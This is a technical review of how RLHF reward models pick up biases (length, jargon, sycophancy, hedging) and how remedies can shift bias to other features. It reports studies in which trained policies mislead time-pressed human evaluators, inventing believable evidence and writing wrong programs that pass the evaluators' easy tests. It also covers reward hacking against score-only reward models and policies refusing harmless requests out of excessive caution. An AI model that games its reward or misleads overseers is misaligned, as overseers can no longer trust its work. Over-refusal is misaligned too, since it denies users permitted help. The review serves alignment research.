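The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about language-technology research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both would have any side effects of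 rewriting.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs. This preference, the most lopsided of the three, therefore shows little sign of learned bias. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, which looks close to neutral by itself but is more than twice the 20.9 per cent for people.

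Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time, slightly more than random choice would have. Comparing only how often people and reward models favour a feature can miss such disagreement. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version in about half of the pairs and the reward models chose it slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on roughly 40 per cent of individual pairs.

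Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, which chose the agreeable version 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If developers used such a judge as the overseer, this preference would bias the labels used to train the reward model.

Some of the measured disagreement is probably noise in the human majority vote. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about 16 per cent of the length pairs, excluding ties. The figure for vagueness was about 57 per cent, but those raters were the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about. Vagueness is also barely a surface feature, since replacing specific claims with broad ones removes information.

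To find where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. A structured response won 65.5 per cent of the time against an unstructured one, and a response with jargon won 54.4 per cent of the time against one without. People disliked jargon when it was the only difference, so in the training data it probably accompanied something they did like, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

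This explanation works less well for other features. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. Length, vagueness and sycophancy correlated about as strongly with the labels in the Skywork sample as with people's choices on the edited pairs. An imbalance in the labels therefore doesn't readily explain why the reward models prefer long or vague answers.

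The design also has a gap, because the people who judged the edited pairs did not produce the Skywork labels, which come from several pooled datasets. If the original labellers liked jargon more than the new raters did, some of the bias that appears to come from the reward model was already in the labels. A cleaner test would have the original labellers judge the edited pairs.

### What the verdicts and the base model contribute

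Researchers can also look for label bias in the verdicts without any reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find the main ways in which paired responses differ. A language model then described each difference, and the researchers estimated how it changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reward models' penalty for hedged answers may therefore originate with the human judges.

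These are correlations, and formatted responses may have been better in other ways. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the figures aren't evidence that raters preferred confident wrong answers to hedged correct ones.

A dataset cannot measure every preference that raters might have. If the two responses in every pair use equally formal language, for example, the verdicts contain no information about whether raters prefer formality. The reward model will still score formal and informal responses differently if its other training has led it to.

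In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed that the base model can be a source of bias. They trained reward models from two language models, Llama with 3 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, using the same preference data and settings. They then had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training on 77,000 Skywork pairs but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

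Neither the overseer nor the data can explain a difference between two reward models that learned from the same verdicts. Narrowing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and that amount did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen. But one-word answers are very unlike ordinary responses, so the preference data may have had unusually little influence on them. The study also measured values rather than surface features such as length.

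Preference training can weaken a bias that a reward model already has. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. With other features held constant, the reward for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09. The model already favored eloquence before it saw these verdicts, and training on them seems to have reduced that preference.

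After the training, the reward model still contradicted the human choice in 26 per cent of pairs. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 86 per cent of the time where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after the training, but only 34 per cent of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times. Some of those disputed human verdicts may be mistakes that the reward model was right not to learn. The two models may also share a bias that people lack.

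### Reward models trained on general users and on experts

If label bias is a large part of the problem, better overseers should help. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared reward models trained on judgments from two groups of people. One group resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other were experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

Their method, ARGO, searches for a written rubric that leads an LLM judge to make the same choices as the reward model. It looks for the rubric that minimizes

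average of KL(reward model's preference probabilities, judge's preference probabilities given the rubric)

If the reward model gives response A a 70 per cent chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 50 per cent, the divergence for that pair is about 0.08. It is zero if they give the same probability. The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with its own criteria and scoring scheme.
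2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the previous attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked.

A top-scoring rubric for the general users' reward model placed relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise, and a penalty for declining to guess.

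The rubric for the experts' reward model credited responses that gave the exact answer requested at a proportionate length. It penalized invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. When important context was missing, it favoured one targeted question over a guess.

Several of these differences concern substance, and on those points the experts' model looks better. But its rubric also contained surface preferences, which suggests that expert labels removed some preferences and introduced others. The rubric favoured refusals of under 60 words, penalised extra tips, and allowed answers in the wrong language if the writing was fluent and natural. A policy could exploit the first two by refusing curtly or by leaving out a useful warning.

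Even that conclusion is tentative, because the two groups saw different prompts and responses. If the experts' prompts included more unsafe requests, their rubric would cover refusals more, no matter who judged the responses. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect differences both between the groups and in what they saw.

ARGO doesn't show whether a preference came from the people or from the reward model's training. The researchers also fitted rubrics directly to general users' raw choices, but they don't report whether these rubrics listed the same biases as those fitted to the reward model, which could have helped to answer this. The rubrics fitted to raw choices reached about 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for those fitted to the reward model. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices.

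A rubric that predicts 76 per cent of the choices still misses about a quarter of them. A rubric that predicts well may also be wrong about the cause, because ARGO does not edit responses to check it. When He and colleagues made such edits, more than half of the plausible explanations they tested failed.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) avoids the problem of different prompts by using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. So the choice of raters changes the labels, probably by more than this, because pairs on which both groups agree internally tend to be easy.

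The two experts, however, disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of pairs in the whole dataset. A reward model trained on one expert's verdicts would therefore learn many labels that another expert would have given differently. Three LLM judges' agreement with the crowd's majority was 4 to 7 points higher than with the experts', so replacing experts with such a judge may bring back some of the crowd's preferences. Jha did not examine which features the two groups valued. A direct test of expert labels would be to train one reward model on each group's verdicts on the same pairs, then compare the two models on edited responses.

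Written principles can also improve an overseer, but they don't guarantee unbiased verdicts. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged responses using the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to the resulting preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Sodhi and colleagues describe another case in which the overseers may have made no mistake. They applied ARGO to a reward model for web pages that preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. The learned rubrics ranked content and appearance above reliability. The reward model had learned from people's comparisons of how pages looked, and a person asked about looks can correctly prefer a page with broken buttons. The error was using the answer to measure overall quality, and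 more careful answers to the same question would not have corrected it. Developers would need to ask about function, or test the buttons separately, as Sodhi and colleagues recommend.

### Hurried overseers and convincing wrong answers

Overseers who know a subject well can still judge badly if they lack time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that a rater's state while judging can bias the verdicts, and that a reward model can learn this bias.

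Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to people with little time. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained policies with three rewards:

- a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments
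- a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena
- a check that a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, which imitated the few simple tests that people had written in a pilot study

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

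| Reward used in training | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the policies invented more believable evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

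*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) re-examines the code and disputes what caused this. It reports that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The policy received only the start of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it, but a persuasive argument could still score well.

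Fluri and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This result does not support their claim that the missing text caused all of the original reward hacking.

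The first author of the original study replied that the reward models lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. Fluri and colleagues answered that those judges had other information to check the arguments against, but reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies therefore stands, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such policies.

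The reward model for arguments learned from the verdicts of people who had no time limit, and the hurried people in this study only judged the results. The model still could not check an answer without the passage, so its failure came from that lack of access rather than from biased labels.

The programming task is closer to label bias, because its reward copied the overseers' habit of running a few easy tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness, so by the usual standard it was the better reward model. The policy learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Fluri and colleagues found a milder version of the same flaw in this task. About a third of the problem descriptions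 were cut short, which may have inflated the effect. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results can't show how much the evaluators would have gained from having more time.

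## Removing one bias and what happens to the others

A reward model can add its own biases to its overseer's preferences, so developers have looked for ways to remove them without collecting new verdicts. They can add training pairs, split the reward into parts, correct the scores afterwards, penalize a feature during training or edit the reward model's activations. Each remedy can work on the feature it targets, but a policy that no longer gets reward from one feature may learn to exploit another.

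### Correcting the data and the scores

One remedy is to add training pairs in which the surface feature cannot predict the verdict. If a developer pairs an answer with a padded copy of itself, for example, the right label is a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss can treat a tie as half a win for each side:

loss = −½ log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

This is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on such pairs pushes the reward for padding toward zero.

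*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes extra training pairs from existing responses. It pairs the response written for a prompt with responses written for other prompts, and labels the mismatched responses as the losers. A losing response can be just as long and polished as the winner, so length and polish don't help to predict the label in these pairs. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on removing biases, report that this method raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent while shortening its responses. But the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent.

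In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026), Kim, Oh and Lee added counterfactual pairs and raised the same kind of win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent. Their length-controlled test of the reward model used only pairs in which the shorter response had won, so a model that penalized length too heavily would have done well on it.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and the policy then trains only against the second. Lamparth and colleagues report that this brought the correlation between quality score and length close to zero with little loss of accuracy, and that the resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same response length. Two later attempts to reproduce the benefit failed. In one, however, the policy ended up worse than before training, so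 that reproduction may have gone wrong.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores:

calibrated reward = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

Here f is a smooth curve, fitted to a sample of responses, that gives the typical reward at each length. The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained on the corrected scores gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. If the longer responses in the sample really are better, the correction also removes the reward they get for being better.

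A length penalty is simpler still. The developer subtracts a fixed, hand-chosen amount from the reward for each token. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) builds such a penalty into DPO. In one of its settings for summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from about 56 to 45 per cent. Changes in the other settings were within the margin of error.

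### Projecting a direction out of the activations

The projection that Fein and colleagues used to trace length bias inside reward models can also serve as a remedy, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. As before, h is the activation from which the model computes its score, and p is the direction that separates answers with a feature, such as hedging, from answers without it. The general formula has an adjustable strength:

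h′ = h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how much of the feature the model registers in this response, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, nothing along p remains. To remove several features at once, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular to each other and then subtract the part of h along each.

If the final layer is linear, so that r = w · h plus a constant, the edit changes the score by −α (p · h)(w · p). The correction is therefore a penalty on the feature as the model represents it, and its size depends on how heavily the final layer weights that direction. The edit also removes anything else the model encodes along p.

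The edit reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer order. It removed much of the penalty on verbose correct answers in the mathematics test, and a direction found on those school problems also worked on RewardBench2. There, the edit reduced DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It slightly raised the correlation for the Llama-based Skywork model, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is the desired change because that model penalizes long answers too much.

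Before the edit, the penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. After it, every model scored the direct version higher on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged version higher on those it got wrong. The models evidently contained some information about their own uncertainty, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden. The edit also significantly reduced the variation between answer positions in three of the five models.

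Fully removing a bias can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the preference for high-confidence labels, and measured the correlation between the label a model favoured and whether the model could identify the correct answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it started at 0.35, barely changed at α = 0.5 and fell to 0.13 at α = 1. The direction removed from the Llama-based model apparently carried information about correctness as well as the bias.

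Removing all three biases lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. However, the statistical test rules out only losses of more than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues could not cleanly remove the bias toward agreeing with the user. No edit they found made the reward models reject wrong suggestions without also making them reject correct ones or causing other harm. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals. They put the preference for particular models' styles in the same class, reasoning that style is entangled with content and may have several sources that vary with the prompt.

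Flattery may be easier to reduce than agreement with users about facts. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to measure sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. With one of their two reward models, increasing N in best-of-N selection made feedback on poems more sycophantic without the penalty and less sycophantic with it. They did not report whether the feedback was still good.

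Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, target formatting with a finer tool. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown formatting and one in plain text.
2. The researchers score each feature by how much more active it is in the formatted version, divided by how much that difference varies between pairs, and keep the top ten.
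3. While the reward model reads a response, they set those ten features to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest.

Accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where style favoured the wrong response rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most features that responded to formatting were in the model's second to fourth layers, which process text at a superficial level.

Sun and colleagues say that suppressing activation differences directly, without the autoencoder, badly damages performance. This seems to conflict with the small losses in Fein and colleagues' tests, but the two groups targeted different biases and different parts of the network, and neither result shows what would happen in the other's setting.

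### How pressure moves to another feature

After Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their reward model's training pairs, it became much more accurate when style was misleading. But on the harmless requests in RM-Bench, which a model ought to answer, its accuracy fell by 44 points when the helpful answer also had the more elaborate style. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model shifted toward short refusals.

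That change was visible in the reward model. The policy can also move to another feature when the reward for that feature has not changed at all. Suppose that responses from the starting policy vary in length and in confidence, each with a variance of 1, and that the covariance between them is −0.5 because longer answers tend to contain more hedges. The reward model adds w_L points per unit of length and w_C per unit of confidence. If both features are normally distributed, the exact solution under a KL penalty shifts their averages by Σw/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix. With β = 1, this gives

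shift in length = w_L − 0.5 × w_C

shift in confidence = w_C − 0.5 × w_L

With weights of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, length rises by 0.75 and confidence does not change. The reward model favours confidence, but the policy's answers also get longer, and longer answers contain more hedges. The added hedges cancel the gain in confidence, so a developer who examined this policy would see only a length problem.

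Now the developer removes the length bias by setting its weight to zero. Length shifts by −0.25 and confidence by 0.5. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but the reward for length no longer offsets it.

The result depends on the covariance. If it were zero, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the length bias. If it were +0.5, removing the length bias would reduce the rise in confidence from 1 to 0.5.

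Real responses provide evidence for both negative and positive covariance. Lamparth and colleagues cite work showing that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, which fits the negative covariance. They also analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. But the models' separate one-word verdicts on the same posts were not reliably linked to length. They also cite work in which a policy trained to exploit either padding or flattery increased both.

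### Relocation and the other possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues define relocation, which they call reward bias substitution, by comparing two policies. Let π be the best policy under the original reward model, and π′ the best policy under the corrected one, with the same starting policy and the same β. For each surface feature φⱼ other than the target, and for the true reward R, they compute

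Δⱼ = average of φⱼ under π′ − average of φⱼ under π

ΔJ = average of R under π′ − average of R under π

The outcome depends on whether any of the other surface features drifts and on whether the true reward rises.

| True reward | No other surface feature drifts | Another surface feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral relocation |
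| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful relocation |

In practice, researchers treat a change within the statistical error as zero. The definition counts drift in either direction, so a fall in confidence, as in the example with positive covariance, would count. This is broader than the usual idea of a policy switching to a new trick. Harmful relocation also requires only that the drift and the loss occur together, not that one caused the other.

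### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a remedy on the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used to test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed on that set can distinguish between success, relocation and overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such measures, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

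Their proof keeps the test set, the reward model and the remedy fixed and changes only the starting policy. Suppose that the true reward is the amount of substance in a response, and that the reward model gives one point per unit each to length, confidence and substance. The remedy removes the point for length. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, with β = 1 and no covariance between confidence and substance, the changes are

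change in confidence = −covariance of length and confidence

change in true reward = −covariance of length and substance

Both covariances are properties of the starting policy, so a developer can't measure them on a test set drawn from another source. The following starting policies, adapted from the proof, would give identical audit results but four different outcomes.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and substance | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
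|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful relocation |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Scores based only on ranking also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. If a remedy halves the spread of the rewards, every response keeps its rank and accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, so several biases may shrink together for a reason unrelated to the targeted feature.

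The theorem shows that these cases exist, not that they are common, and audit scores are still useful. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on labels with varying amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the performance of the resulting policies under best-of-N selection, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Such a score can help a developer a lot in choosing between a good reward model and a bad one, but it is weaker evidence that removing one particular bias has done no harm elsewhere.

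If the test responses come from the starting policy itself, the developer can reweight each one by exp(r/β), as Aouad and colleagues did, to estimate the averages under both optimized policies without training either. These estimates become unreliable when training would lead to responses that the starting policy rarely produces, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

The converse theorem shows that the average true reward and the average of every listed surface feature under both optimized policies are enough to determine the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those averages. In practice, having an overseer estimate the true reward of new responses is expensive, but comparing two policies requires only a sample from each, which the overseer can judge directly.

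Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. They suggest reporting changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the spread of the reward scores. If quality falls, they suggest repeating the test with the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something informative.

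### A length penalty in training

To see whether relocation happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They changed the reward to

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

and trained four policies from different random seeds at each of three values of λ. Afterwards they measured each policy's accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer to a factual question and state a probability of being right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is uninformative.

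| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

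With the stronger penalty, responses became shorter, as intended. The policy also became more confident but was right less often, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes. MMLU accuracy and the tendency to give in to the user did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have judged the penalty a success.

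This meets the definition of harmful relocation, at least if TriviaQA accuracy stands for the true reward. It is less clear how well the result fits the mechanism. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in the policy's new responses. They infer this from other evidence that reward models favour high stated confidence and penalize hedges, and because hedges are easy to cut. They also did not measure whether the penalized policies declined to answer more often, though they consider this unlikely to explain the results.

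The penalty was crude as well. At λ = 8, a response loses 4 points for being 50 tokens longer than another, whereas adding lists to how-to guides raised the same reward model's score by only 2.3 points. Unpenalized training lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct, though a 256-token cap in training may have limited it. The weaker penalty brought the average length back to about where it had started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy at that setting were at best borderline statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds. It could also mean that most of the damage comes from pushing length below its natural level.

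The estimates are uncertain even at λ = 8, where the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm without common tests detecting it. Because it used only one small policy and one reward model, it provides little evidence about how often a carefully fitted remedy would do the same.

### Testing published remedies again

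Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published remedies for length bias, the calibration curve and the projection, on the five reward models from the earlier tests. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected one response before correction and one after. A win rate above 50 per cent means that an LLM judge preferred the corrected model's selections, after controlling for length.

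| Reward model | Correlation of reward and length within prompts | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
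| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Calibration seemed to work very well when the researchers pooled responses to different prompts. The average strength of the correlation with length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares responses to the same prompt, where the correlation had been much weaker. Subtracting a curve fitted to the pooled data therefore overcorrected, and all four recent models then favoured shorter responses. On GSM8K, by contrast, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the accuracy of the AllenAI model's selections fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

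The effects on quality in the table are small, and the researchers used the same untuned calibration setting for every reward model. Projection did better on most measures, but Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Projection also failed on the AllenAI model, even though it had greatly improved that model's accuracy with verbose mathematics answers. Nobody measured confidence or flattery in the selected responses, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from a shift to another bias.

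The same gap appears across the 30 works in the survey. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the re-test. Twelve report that the policy improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen either do not isolate the remedy's effect on the policy's quality or do not measure it. None of the 30 measures the policy's confidence.

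Lamparth and colleagues conclude that no published method has shown a clean success by their standard. This is not evidence that the methods move bias elsewhere. Most of the papers predate the standard, and the twelve that report better policies may well include real successes.

Meeting the standard would not rule out other biases either, because it covers only the features on the list. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a length penalty on three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies' quality still declined late in training, and the paper's examples show them refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution. The researchers did not check whether policies trained without the penalty refused less. But a developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed the refusals.

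## Labels that include the overseer's reasoning

The remedies for length and hedging depend on someone listing the features to correct. Developers can instead collect labels that include the overseer's reasons, which make the basis for each verdict clearer. In the earlier example of two explanations of a tax rule, the verdict alone didn't show whether the overseer had chosen the winner for its length or its accuracy. A note that the losing explanation gives the wrong threshold would leave little doubt that the reason was accuracy.

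Including the overseer's reasons in the labels could help the reward model learn which properties of a response the overseer cared about. A reward model that writes out its own reasons before scoring can also work through a calculation or compare two claims, which it may not manage in a single reading. In the earlier example, where a correctness estimate competes with length, this might raise the estimate's accuracy from 65 to 85 per cent, at which point the best predictor no longer follows length. But reasons cannot replace evidence that only the overseer had, such as test results.

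### Reward models that write before they score

*Generative Verifiers* (2024), from Google, treated reward modelling as next-word prediction. As the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it, the model reads a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the reward. Other models, such as Auto-J, write a critique of the response along with their verdict. Researchers call both kinds generative reward models.

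Critiques improve a reward model only if they are good enough. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques written by language models to the preference data. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama as the base model, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the reward model's scores on all five parts of the evaluation, while critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of them. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers images as well as text, trains one part of a reward model to write critiques like those of human annotators and another part to turn a critique into a score. After training, the second part takes the first part's critique as input, so a mistake in the critique can carry over into the score.

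Some direct evidence supports the hope that reasoning reduces reliance on surface features. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested LLM judges with and without reasoning on answers that differed in irrelevant ways, such as their order or length. On the hard chat questions, the judges that reasoned first were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent, depending on the bias. The answers were fixed, though, with no policy training against the judges.

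### Learning the scores or the reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most direct test of this idea in actual training. The team, from Meta and Yale, adapted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their overseer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to responses to a broad mixture of instructions, which yielded about 164,000 training examples. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to predict the scores in one of two ways:

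- Score-only reward models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly.
- Reasoning reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its score, which is called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning on the scores.

If the overseer's score is s and the reward model predicts ŝ, the reward in that second stage was

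1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

or −1 if the output contained no valid score. This stage mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5 to 10 per cent of the outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1 per cent were.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these reward models for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out instructions.

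Every score-only reward model led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the reward model, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger reward models, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths the team tried with the 14-billion-parameter reward model and the Llama policy.

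When policies were trained against the reasoning reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model was too small to have this effect. Policies trained against it still declined, although less severely than those trained against the score-only model of the same size.

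The reward models had to learn the reasoning of their particular overseer, gpt-oss-120b, because reasoning before scoring was not enough by itself. When the team trained reasoning reward models by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the overseer's reasoning, the policies hacked them much as they had hacked the score-only models. An untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, used as a reasoning judge, produced only limited improvement.

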